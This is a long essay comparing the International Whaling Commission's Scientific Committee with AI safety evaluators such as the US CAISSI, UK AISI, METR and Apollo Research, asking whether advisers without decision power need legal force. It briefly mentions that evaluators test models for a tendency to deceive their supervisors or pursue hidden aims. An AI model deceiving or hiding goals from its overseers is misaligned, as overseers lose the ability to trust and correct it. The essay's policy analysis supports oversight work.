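# Scientific advice without decision power, from the whaling commission's Scientific Committee to AI safety evaluators

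## The whaling committee, the AI evaluators and what it means to advise

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling. Its 89 member governments each have one vote in a political assembly, the Commission, which sets the rules on which whales may be hunted and how many. The Scientific Committee studies the whale populations and advises the Commission on catch limits, but has no power to set them. Since the Committee was founded in 1950, the Commission has often refused its advice, sometimes allowing more whaling than the scientists thought safe and sometimes less than they thought possible.

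AI safety evaluators are in a similar position, because most of them report what they find but cannot stop a model's release, which someone else decides. These public or private bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as a capacity to help with biological weapons or a tendency to deceive the people supervising the model. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it.

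People disagree about what advisers without decision power can achieve, and the history of whaling lends some support to three different views. The first is that advice achieves little until law gives it force. The second is that scientists do better to stay out of decisions, because taking part brings politics into the science. The third, more pessimistic view is that interests and values settle the outcome whatever the scientists find. No published work appears to have compared the whaling committee with the AI evaluators, so the comparison here is argued from two separate literatures, and it does not hold in every respect.

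### The 1946 convention

The governments that signed the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* wanted to provide for "the proper conservation of whale stocks" and so to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". They admitted in the preamble that whalers had overfished one area after another and one species after another. They assumed that whale populations would grow if whaling were properly regulated, so limiting catches now would allow larger catches later.

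If the premise holds, the two aims agree in the long run. They conflict in the short run, when a depleted population needs a break from hunting and the fleet still needs whales to catch. The drafters saw this and hedged, saying that governments should bring the stocks to their best level "as rapidly as possible without causing widespread economic and nutritional distress". Delegates could therefore quote the preamble to support either cutting catches or postponing the cut.

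The binding rules are in the Schedule, an annex that forms part of the convention. It covers protected species, seasons, closed waters, size limits, gear and the maximum catch per season. The Commission can amend the Schedule without renegotiating the treaty, but only by a three-fourths majority of the members voting. A simple majority is enough for its other decisions, including non-binding recommendations to governments.

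The environmental news site Mongabay reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) that all 89 member governments sent delegates to the Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. If all 89 voted for or against an amendment, it would need 67 votes to pass, and 23 governments could block it. A blocking minority can keep the existing rule in force. This favoured high catch limits during the decades of Antarctic whaling and now favours the moratorium, the zero catch limits for commercial whaling that the Commission adopted in 1982 and that took effect from 1986. The moratorium remained in place after the Hobart meeting, where Grenada withdrew a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling.

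Under Article V of the convention, amendments to the Schedule "shall be based on scientific findings". They must also be necessary for the convention's purposes and "take into consideration" the interests of whaling companies and the buyers of their products. The requirement on science is stronger, since "based on" asks for more than "take into consideration". But the drafters did not say whose findings count, or what the Commission should do when scientists disagree. Nor did they set up a tribunal to check amendments against the clause. The convention does not mention the Scientific Committee, which the Commission created later under a general power to set up "such committees as it considers desirable". So the convention does not require the Commission to ask the Committee for advice, follow it, or explain a refusal.

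Article V also bars the Commission from limiting the number of ships or allotting quotas to particular factory ships or land stations. It could set a total catch, and Antarctic fleets then raced one another for their share of it.

A government that loses the vote has a further defence, the objection, which is a formal refusal of a Schedule amendment. It works in stages:

- After the Commission notifies governments of an amendment, they have ninety days in which to object. If none does, the amendment binds everyone. The changes that the Commission made at Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, for example, came into effect on 29 December, according to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018).
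- If one government objects, the amendment waits another ninety days for everyone, and the others may object in their turn. A late objection extends the window, so that every government has at least thirty days to react to the last one received in that period.
- The amendment then binds only the governments that have not objected. An objector stays free of it until it chooses to withdraw the objection.

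The second stage matters most for scientific advice. A whaling nation that accepts a lower catch limit while a competitor objects leaves its share of the whales to that competitor, so one objection gives other nations a reason to object too. Supporters of a strict limit therefore need both three-fourths of the votes and a limit that the main whaling nations will tolerate, because a stricter one would mostly restrain governments with no whaling fleet.

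Governments have other ways to avoid the convention's rules. Under Article VIII, any of them may grant its nationals a special permit to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under these permits is exempt from the convention, including its catch limits. The permit holder must process the whales as far as practicable, and the government decides what happens to the proceeds. Each government also polices its own ships and prosecutes its own offenders. Any member can leave with about six months' notice, as Japan did in 2019.

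### The Scientific Committee

*Scientific Committee Handbook*, by Donovan and Hammond, gives the fullest plain account of how the Committee works, though it dates from about 2010 and some of its timings may have changed. It traces the Committee's foundation partly to the clause on scientific findings. Most of the Committee's members are national delegates nominated by the member governments, which also decide on whaling, rather than independent experts picked by the Commission. Each government may send as many delegates as it likes.

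The Committee's chair also invites scientists for their expertise, some at the IWC's expense. These invited participants sit with the delegates and can join fully in the scientific work, but the Committee expects them to use discretion on "potentially controversial" recommendations, and the chair may rule them out of order. Representatives of certain intergovernmental organisations, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, also sit with the delegates, as non-voting members. Observers from campaign groups receive the papers and normally stay silent.

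The Committee's procedures give it some protection against the influence of its national delegations. Each delegation has one vote, but the Committee does not vote on scientific questions. It looks for consensus, and where it finds none, its report sets out what "some" members think and what "others" think. The heads of delegation elect the chair, normally for three years. When presenting the results to the Commission, the chair sits beside the IWC's head of science, not with a national delegation, to show that the chair speaks for the Committee.

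Specialist groups, fourteen of them at the 2010 meeting, draft sections of the report on particular populations or methods. The full Committee can accept or reject their conclusions, and only the full Committee makes recommendations to the Commission. Parts of the report may go first to other IWC bodies. Advice on commercial catch limits used to go to a Technical Committee, which had not met for several years when Donovan and Hammond wrote. The report becomes public no later than the opening of the Commission's meeting. Until then it is confidential, although members may discuss it with their own governments' commissioners. The IWC prints the report in its own journal, and in some years it has run to more than 400 pages with annexes.

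The Commission retains power over the Committee. It approves the Committee's research budget (£308,320 for 2009/10), sets its broad agenda and controls its rules of procedure. In 2024 it agreed by consensus to change one of those rules, as the International Whaling Commission's *CO2451 Recommendation 2024 by Consensus* (2024) records.

The Committee has an even smaller role in special permits. Governments must submit proposed permits for its review, and it considers, among other things, whether the research requires killing whales and whether the catch would harm the population, but it can only comment. For years, the scientists who had proposed a permit took part in discussing it, and the review rarely ended in agreement. In 2009 the Commission accepted a new procedure in which a small panel of specialists reviews the proposal first, and the proposers attend only to present it and answer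 questions. This improved the review, but the government that issues the permit still makes the decision.

### The AI evaluators

The US government's evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in 2026, the same year President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

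NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries. The tasks listed there include no power to demand a model or delay a release. Much like the whaling convention, the mandate has two aims. The centre is to test for danger, but also to serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

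The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In June 2026 Trump added a second voluntary channel by executive order. Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to thirty days before "trusted partners" receive it (Taft, a law firm, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" scheme.

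The order gives one official, the director of the National Security Agency, a real decision to make. The director both sets the test for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because no outside expert is there to catch mistakes. But the director's ruling determines only which models participating developers are asked to share, not which models they may sell.

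CAISSI's reporting line has become less clear. Formally, it answers to the Commerce Department. In October 2026 the administration was planning to have three of CAISSI's senior officials report to two White House officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an account in The Information. A month later, two former officials described an informal request to report to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

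That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has no statutory power to compel access to a model or block a release, and it tests what developers agree to share. It reports its findings to ministers and the developer concerned, and publishes some of them.

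Private evaluators have no public mandate. METR, a research nonprofit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden aims. When either examines an unreleased model, its agreement with the developer determines which version it can test, for how long, and what it may say afterwards. The developer receives the report first. The public may learn of it from the evaluator or from the system card, the document developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

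An AI evaluator usually advises one company or one government, while the Scientific Committee advises an assembly of states. A company that accepts a recommendation can act on it the same week, because it needs no three-fourths majority and no rival can weaken the decision by objecting to it. But the Committee's report reaches every member government, including those with no whaling fleet and those that want whaling to end, and any of them can take up a finding that the whalers would rather ignore. A private evaluator's report may go only to the company that supplied the model and stands to profit from releasing it. Whaling governments also supplied evidence on their own industry, but other governments had scientists who could challenge it.

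AI testing has no real counterpart to the objection, because a developer that dislikes a voluntary scheme can stay out of it.

### How advice fails

Scientific advice can fail to have any effect for several reasons, and the usual complaint about the whaling commission, that it ignored the scientists, covers only one of them.

- **The decision-maker hears the advice and refuses it.** In the early 1960s the Commission kept the Antarctic catch limit well above what its scientific advisers had told it the whales could sustain.
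- **The advice is too vague to use.** A Committee report in which "some" members favour a cut and "others" see no need for one gives a commissioner no figure to vote for.
- **The adviser lacks the evidence.** Soviet fleets falsified their catch reports from the late 1940s into the 1970s, and the Committee estimated whale numbers from the false figures.
- **The adviser may not publish.** By November 2026 CAISSI had stopped releasing its research, the Associated Press found, though NIST was inviting public comment on one of the centre's draft guides.

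These problems need different remedies. A law requiring the decision-maker to follow the advice would deal with refusal, but not with false data. It might even make false data more common, because people who know that a finding will bind them have more reason to hide the evidence for it. A right to publish is of little use to advisers who haven't reached a definite conclusion.

The failures are also easy to confuse. Scientists who expect their advice to be refused may make it too vague to refuse, and the minutes will then record the vague advice but not the political problem behind it. A developer that gives an evaluator only three days with a model may never have to reject a recommendation, because the evaluator will not have found enough to make one. If few recommendations are refused, the adviser may therefore be persuasive, timid or badly informed.

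### Influence and credibility

An adviser may have or lose influence, credibility or both. Influence is how much advice changes what decision-makers or others do, while credibility is how much people believe the adviser's findings, whether or not anyone acts on them.

Influence is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the advice. Suppose scientists recommend a catch limit of 5,000 whales, and a commission that would otherwise have chosen 15,000 settles on 10,000. The scientists were overruled but still saved up to 5,000 whales. Now suppose an evaluator urges a developer to delay a model, and the developer delays it only because the data centre is not ready. The evaluator had no influence. The easiest measure, how often decision-makers follow advice, would count the first case as a failure and the second as a success. It also leaves out others who might use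 a finding, such as courts, legislatures and customers.

Advisers can remain credible even when their advice is rejected. A commissioner may believe every number in a report and still vote against it because jobs at home depend on whaling. Credibility can also be an adviser's only source of influence. The Scientific Committee has no say over special permits, so its comments on them carry only as much weight as governments and the public choose to give them.

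AI evaluators face a further complication because the developer can use their credibility too, and it benefits more when the evaluator has a better reputation. If the developer writes in a system card that a respected outside body tested the model, that will reassure many readers, even if the developer set aside that body's main recommendation.

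## The case that advice needs legal force, from the Antarctic quotas of 1949 to 1967

People who hold the first view think that advisers lose whenever their advice is expensive to follow, and that only law can change this. Their argument has three premises:

- The people who profit from an activity bear most of the cost of restraining it, so they have a reason to resist.
- They can refuse advice freely, because nothing happens to them if they do.
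- While they refuse, damage builds up that later action cannot fully repair.

They conclude that advisers need binding power, which does not quite follow from their three premises. If the premises are all true, somebody must be able to overrule the people who profit, but that could be a regulator or a court that listens to scientists rather than the scientists themselves.

### The calls for legal force in AI

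British politicians made versions of this argument several times in 2025 and 2026. In a House of Commons debate in December 2025, one speaker asked for "a strengthened statutory remit for the AI Security Institute" and regretted that the government planned no AI bill that session (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The speaker also raised the point about delay, calling it "damage control" rather than regulation for Parliament to deal with deepfake pornography years after leaving it out of the Online Safety Act 2023.

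On 7 September 2026 researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to UK Parliament's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026). The committee worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, rather than the dangerous abilities that AISI tests for, so its call supports AI law in general more than it supports new powers for evaluators.

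In November, a Commons committee addressed the evaluators' own problem more directly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop.

These proposals would create different powers. A right of access would let AISI examine a model whose developer would rather not share it, but the developer could still ignore the results. A power to stop would let an official block or halt a model after seeing the evidence. A licensing requirement would prevent the developer from releasing anything until somebody approved it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give AISI a right of access, although their own recommendations mostly concern widening AISI's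 work beyond testing models before release.

### A guessed quota

The whaling commission's first two decades offer the best historical support for giving advice legal force, because whalers refused advice for years while the whales disappeared. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* gives the fullest account. Holt took part in the dispute as one of the Commission's scientific advisers and blames the whaling governments for much of what happened, but official catch statistics confirm the outline of his account.

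The Antarctic quota began as a guess, because nobody knew how many whales there were. At a conference in 1944 the Americans proposed a limit of 15,000 blue whale units a season, the British 20,000 and the Norwegians 16,000. The senior scientists of the three delegations settled on 16,000. One of them later recalled that the other two liked the figure because it "looked more reliable" than 15,000 or 20,000 (Andresen 1993, *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*). The scientists reasoned that 16,000 would halve the catch of 1937/38. They also assumed that the whales had multiplied during the war, which later research did not confirm. The delegates cared more about establishing a limit than about the number, which they hoped to lower later.

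The 1946 conference kept the figure, and so did the Commission at its first meeting in 1949. Andresen describes this as a "perfect match" between scientific advice and regulation, but the two matched only because they were the same guess.

The unit used for the quota caused as much trouble as the quota's size. Whaling companies had devised the blue whale unit in the 1930s to share out oil production. It counted one blue whale as equal to 2 fin, 2.5 humpback or 6 sei whales. A fleet could fill a quota of 12 units with 12 blue whales, 72 sei whales or any equivalent mixture, so the quota protected no individual species. When blue whales became rare, fin whales kept the ships in business, and the crews still killed any blue whale they met, because it counted the same as two fin whales and took less work to catch than two.

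The catches followed this pattern. In 1949/50 the fleets took 16,062 blue whale units, including 6,168 blue whales, according to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965). By 1958/59 the total had fallen 5%, to 15,301 units, while the blue whale catch had fallen 81%, to 1,191. The Commission had shortened the blue whale season, which explains some of the drop, but the fleets had replaced the blue whales with fin whales, whose catch rose from 18,061 to 25,837. The fleets turned next to sei whales, taking 19,874 in 1964/65, compared with 101 in 1949/50. Scientists repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species, but the Commission answered that this was impracticable and did not abandon the unit until 1972.

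The convention's ban on quotas for individual ships made matters worse, because companies raced each other for whales and bought more and faster boats to win. Between 1946/47 and 1955/56 the number of catcher boats rose from 129 to 257, and the season shrank from 121 days to 58. The owners then needed a high quota to pay for the boats.

### A warning without a number

By 1954 a group of the Commission's scientists thought the whales could sustain a catch of about 11,000 to 12,000 units. They expected the Commission to refuse so large a cut, so they instead proposed reducing the catch in stages, starting with 14,500 units for 1955/56. Holt thinks they were "playing politics". The Commission set 15,000 for that season and reached 14,500 a year later, after the Netherlands and seven other governments had objected to its first attempt.

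The scientists relied heavily on the ages of dead whales, which they estimated by counting layers in the waxy ear plug, ridges on the baleen plates and signs of past pregnancies in the ovaries. They used the ages to estimate how fast whales were dying, and so whether a population was shrinking. In 1956 a Norwegian, Ottestad, combined such evidence in a mathematical model of the fin whale population. The model depended on a guess at how many fin whales there had been before whaling, but it convinced most of his colleagues that the stock was falling sharply.

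In 1957 scientists from France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom warned that the Antarctic catch was "dangerously high". They asked for a cut but gave no figure, and did the same in 1958, so a commissioner who wanted to act on the warning had no specific cut to propose.

The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper dissented throughout, arguing that the evidence was too weak to support any recommendation. This position suited the Dutch government. Norway could retire one factory ship and keep the rest profitable, but the Dutch had only one. In the 1990s critics accused Slijper of dishonesty. Holt, who had disagreed with Slijper, finds only slight circumstantial evidence for this and notes that Slijper brought more scientific material to the 1954 meeting than anyone else.

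Slijper was partly right about the methods. He wanted researchers to check the estimated ages by marking young whales and examining them when they were caught years later. Scientists eventually stopped using baleen ridges and ovaries to estimate age, and they found that the ages estimated from ear plugs were half the true ages for fin and blue whales. But the correct ages would have made the decline look worse, which would have strengthened the majority's case. The Dutch delegation used these reasonable doubts to argue for a higher quota, and in 1958 it proposed going back to 16,000 units.

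The Commission kept the limit at 14,500 that year, and all five countries with Antarctic fleets (Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) objected. The limit went back to 15,000. Then Norway, the Netherlands and Japan gave notice that they would leave the convention. Norway promised to stay if the five agreed in time on how to divide the catch. They did not, and Norway and the Netherlands left in mid-1959. Japan changed its mind and stayed.

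To win back Norway and the Netherlands, the Commission suspended the Antarctic limit for two seasons. The five governments chose their own limits, and those for 1961/62 added up to about 17,800 units, more than the Commission had ever allowed. Norway soon returned, and the Netherlands rejoined in 1962.

### The Committee of Three

At the same meeting in 1960, the Commission decided to appoint three scientists from countries without Antarctic fleets who specialized in population dynamics, the mathematical study of how populations grow and shrink. It also declared that it would bring the catch limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964. The United States had worked for this behind the scenes, because it was promoting similar commissions for fisheries and feared that the collapse of this one would discredit them. Japan agreed only in principle, and it later became clear that it did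 not want to promise to follow advice before seeing it.

The members of this Committee of Three were D. G. Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand, and Holt, who was British but worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). J. A. Gulland, also of the FAO, joined later, making it a Committee of Four. They and the Commission's own scientists put more than a million items of data onto punch cards for computer analysis. The whaling countries failed to approve £8,000 in time for a joint meeting, which delayed the work by at least a year. The fleets killed 18,668 fin whales in the season before the final report arrived.

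That report finally gave the Commission numbers in 1963. Blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. The fin whale population could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units, but would recover only if the catch was much smaller. If whalers left fin whales alone after one more season, in about 11 years the population would be large enough to supply 20,000 a year. If they kept taking more than 5,000 a year, it would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years. The scientists could not give a figure for sei whales.

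Commissioners proposed limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units. They adopted 10,000, the limit proposed by Japan and the Soviet Union. Many who voted for it preferred 4,000, but they expected at least three whaling countries to object to that limit, and those objections would have brought back the old limit of 15,000. The Commission also protected humpbacks throughout the southern hemisphere and blue whales in most of the Antarctic.

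The 1964 meeting went worse. The United States and Australia proposed a limit of 4,000 units, falling to 2,000 in two years, which they considered compatible with the scientific advice. The four remaining whaling countries voted against it, citing Article V's clause on the interests of the industry. Every other proposal failed too, so the Commission missed its own deadline with no limit in force. The whaling countries settled on a voluntary limit of 8,000 units.

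By then the scientists were threatening to stop helping. The FAO told the Commission in 1964 not to expect its collaboration if governments used the studies only for "the more efficient destruction of the resource". By June 1965 Johan Ruud, the Norwegian chair of the Scientific Committee, had resigned because the Commission kept ignoring the Committee's advice, and no other member would replace him. It is hard to tell whether either protest moved the governments, since catches were collapsing at the same time.

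At a special meeting in May 1965, the Commission agreed unanimously on a limit of 4,500 blue whale units for the next season. Further cuts followed in 1966 and 1967. In the table, the advice comes from Holt, and the limits and catches come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics and its later volume, *International Whaling Statistics LXVI* (1970). All figures are in blue whale units, and the catches cover the factory-ship fleets but not the shore stations.

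| Season | Limit advised | Limit set | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960/61 | No figure | None | 16,434 |
| 1961/62 | No figure | None | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | No figure, report delayed | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | Well under 2,500 for fin whales; no blue whales or humpbacks; no figure for sei whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | As for 1963/64 | None; voluntary 8,000 | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | About 2,500, unless the Commission bound itself to later cuts | 4,500 | 4,091 |
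| 1966/67 | Below 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,512 |
| 1967/68 | No single figure; sustainable catch put at 3,100 to 3,600 | 3,200 | 2,804 |

The limit of 3,200 set in 1967 was below most of the range that scientists estimated the whales could sustain, but above its lower end, and according to Holt the estimates of those years later proved far too optimistic. Andresen, following an earlier history, is therefore generous in counting it as the first limit below the scientists' estimates. Because the limit still counted all species together and the fleets caught few fin whales, they could kill 10,357 sei whales in 1967/68 without exceeding it. Even the highest estimate, from Japanese scientists, put the sustainable catch of sei whales at 7,500.

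The change between 1964 and 1967 gives the legal argument some support. The promise that the Commission broke in 1964 was in a non-binding resolution. In 1965 it made a similar promise in the Schedule, which is binding, and no government objected. Under the 1966 wording, printed in the Australian Treaty Series' *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1966), the 1967/68 catch "shall be less than the combined sustainable yields" of fin and sei whales. The Commission then set a limit that could plausibly meet that test, and a notice in a compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission records that again nobody objected. But only three Antarctic whaling countries were left by then, and they were running out of whales, so the binding promise may have mattered less than its timing suggests.

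### The cost of delay

Refusing scientific advice for a few years does lasting harm. Suppose a population of 100,000 whales grows by 4% a year. Whalers could take 4,000 a year without reducing it, but they take 10,000.

| | Whales | Sustainable catch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| After one year | 94,000 | 3,760 |
| After two years | 87,760 | 3,510 |
| After three years | 81,270 | 3,251 |

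The loss grows each year, because a smaller population produces fewer young while the whalers kill the same number of whales. At first, they would have to cut their catch by 60% to make it sustainable. After three years, the cut would have to be more than 67%, which makes the advice harder to accept. If they stopped whaling at that point, the population would need more than five years to get back to 100,000. If they carried on, they would kill the last whale after about 13 years.

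A real population's growth rate varies with its size. An unhunted population hardly grows, and moderate hunting can speed up its growth by leaving more food for the survivors. The example fits a population that whalers have reduced well below its most productive size, as the Committee of Three believed had happened to fin whales.

The whalers may still gain from the delay. In the example, they catch 18,000 more whales over three years than they would have at the sustainable level, and afterwards they can catch about 750 fewer each year permanently. If prices and costs stay the same, this is profitable whenever they can earn more than 4% a year by investing the money elsewhere. Holt credits the mathematician Colin Clark with showing this in the 1970s. When a population grows more slowly than invested money, the most profitable course is to use it up and invest the proceeds. Many people in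 the 1960s had assumed that whalers would accept limits once they understood that their own future depended on the whales. Clark's result suggests that whalers could understand this and still refuse, which is a good reason to want a law.

The comparison with AI is weaker here because a dangerous model does not deplete a stock that must breed to recover. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot undo harm already done. But it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so rejecting advice once may cause permanent damage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

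### Quotas the fleets could not fill

One reply to the legal argument is that the Commission lowered its quotas after fleets had failed to fill them, so the advisers' lack of power was not what mattered. The catch statistics partly support this. In 1963 the Commission cut the quota by a third, from 15,000 units to 10,000, but the fleets had caught only 11,306 the season before, so they gave up at most 12%. The voluntary limit of 8,000 was 5% below the previous catch.

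A catcher boat's average yield fell from 122 barrels of whale oil a day in 1956/57 to 34 in 1965/66, even though the average boat's engine had become 50% more powerful. Andresen doubts that the Commission had achieved anything by then, and thinks the whales might have been no worse off without any regulation, at least by the early 1960s.

The 1965 limit of 4,500 units required a large cut, to 36% below the previous season's catch. The earlier limits also restrained some of the fleets. Since 1962 the whaling countries had divided each year's total among themselves by a separate agreement, and in 1963/64 Japan and the Soviet Union reported catches almost exactly equal to their shares and stopped. Soviet fleets were falsifying their reports, so only the Japanese figure is good evidence of restraint. The total catch fell short of the limit because Norway and the Netherlands each caught only slightly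 more than half their shares. Without a limit, Japan would probably have caught more.

The reply still weakens the legal argument somewhat, because of when the whales were killed. The majority called the catch dangerously high in March 1957, and the Commission received a figure for fin whales in 1963. Factory-ship fleets killed about 150,000 fin whales in the six seasons between, and about 26,000 in the four seasons after that. So 85% of these whales were killed before the scientists had a number that a law could have enforced. If their advice had been binding in 1958, the Commission would have had to obey a warning that didn't specify a limit.

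A stronger law could have dealt with that, such as one requiring a fixed cut whenever most of the scientists thought a population was falling. In those years the scientists also needed money, better data and a right to see it. In 1958 they asked for the catch records of each factory ship to find out why sei whale catches were rising, but the whaling countries withheld the records as commercial secrets. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be a right of access to models, which might do more good at first than a power to block them.

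### Objections and departures

The other reply is that the Commission itself could not bind a government determined to refuse. The five whaling countries escaped the 14,500 limit in 1958 by objecting. In 1960 the Commission tried to shorten the blue whale season by two weeks, and four of them objected. In 1965 it banned factory ships from hunting sperm whales in warm and temperate seas, and Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected.

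If the convention had obliged the Commission to adopt the Committee of Three's advice in 1963, the whaling countries could have objected to the new limit and kept the old one of 15,000, which was more than they could catch. The commissioners actually chose 10,000, which was worse than the advice but better than 15,000. To make the scientists' figure binding, the convention would have had to abolish the right to object and probably the right to leave, and governments that wanted those rights in 1946 might never have signed it.

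Legal force could work better for AI evaluators than it did for the whaling commission, at least within one country. A company cannot opt out of an act of Parliament the way a government could opt out of a whaling quota by objecting within ninety days. If it wants to sell its model in Britain, it must obey or risk a penalty, so a British regulator with the power to stop a model's sale could bind companies in a way the commission could never bind governments.

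The same difficulty arises with foreign developers, and several of the leading ones are American. A company might keep a model out of Britain rather than submit it for testing, much as Norway left the convention rather than accept a limit without a guaranteed share. Its own government might also obstruct testing. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI went 17 days without access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A British law requiring access could have applied to the companies but not to the White House, so the companies would have had to choose between complying with the law and complying with the White House's request.

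## The case for keeping scientists out of decisions, from the stock rules of the 1970s to the 1982 moratorium

Some people think scientists should not have the power to block a product or close a hunt, even if somebody should. They argue that this power would make a scientific body worth capturing, so governments and companies would start to care who sits on it and what it finds. Its members would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment can tell them, because the answer depends on what people value and who would suffer the harm. And a company will show more to an adviser than to a regulator who could use the evidence against it. They want scientists to report what they find and leave the decision to someone who answers to the public.

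The argument doesn't rule out regulation. A government could keep its testers as advisers and give a separate regulator the power to stop a model, which would satisfy many people who hold the first view. But a developer would soon realize that whatever it showed the testers could reach the regulator.

### The reasons for making AISI and CAISSI advisers

When the British government set up AISI, ministers told Parliament that it was "not a regulator" and would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). They mostly stated this without arguing for it, but they gave some reasons. Tests might miss the limits of what a model can do, so AISI would not declare any system safe. Ministers also hoped that it could become a "trusted intermediary". Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival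 developers can tell one another, and developers had no clear way to tell the government, so a body they all trusted might learn things that none of them would publish.

Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar points in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name. They thought the science was "too nascent" for certification and wanted to be a "constructive partner" helping developers fix weak safeguards. By October 2026 they were proposing technical practices for the whole industry, but they wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

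Ministers have defended the arrangement on other grounds. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach suits a bank's lending software better than a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the danger from such a model begins before any regulated business uses it.

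A year later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised as AI minister to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". Narayan's example was the factory inspectorate, which Britain created in 1833 because its child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The example supports the first view at least as well, since the inspectors had a law to enforce, which AISI lacks. Narayan has also told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

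In the United States, supporters of CAISI mostly want it to be a channel for information. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends making it a "front door" for companies that want government help and having it receive voluntary, confidential reports from companies. The think tank IFP points out that competing developers keep much of what they know about their models secret, and that policymakers get few briefings because the government lacks the experts to give them. IFP wants to raise the centre's annual budget to $84 million from about $15 million, which includes a temporary loan, but does not argue against giving it regulatory powers.

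Voluntary sharing has given evaluators a good deal of access. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. The AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British testers details of their safeguards and tools that the public cannot use. Advisers can therefore learn a lot this way, but a regulator might learn at least as much. Bank supervisors, for example, see confidential accounts because the law entitles them to. The better argument for voluntary sharing is that a regulator can demand only what it knows to ask for, while a friendly engineer may mention a problem that no outsider has thought of.

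The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The whaling commission's scientists, like AISI, had no regulatory powers, yet in 1958 the whaling countries refused to give them the catch records of individual factory ships. Those countries had reason to fear the scientists' findings, because even non-binding advice can be expensive if other governments believe it.

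The same Commons committee agrees with the second view on acceptable risk, and wants such decisions to rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament". It also wants powers to compel access and halt a deployment. The two positions are consistent because a minister could use those powers on AISI's advice.

### Three classes of whale stock

In the 1970s, the whaling commission came closest to letting its scientists decide. In 1974 it adopted the New Management Procedure, which sorted whale stocks (populations, or parts of populations, that the Commission manages separately) into three classes, each with set consequences for catches. The Scientific Committee still only advised, and the Commission voted on the classes and limits. But once commissioners had accepted a classification, they had little choice about the quota under the rule.

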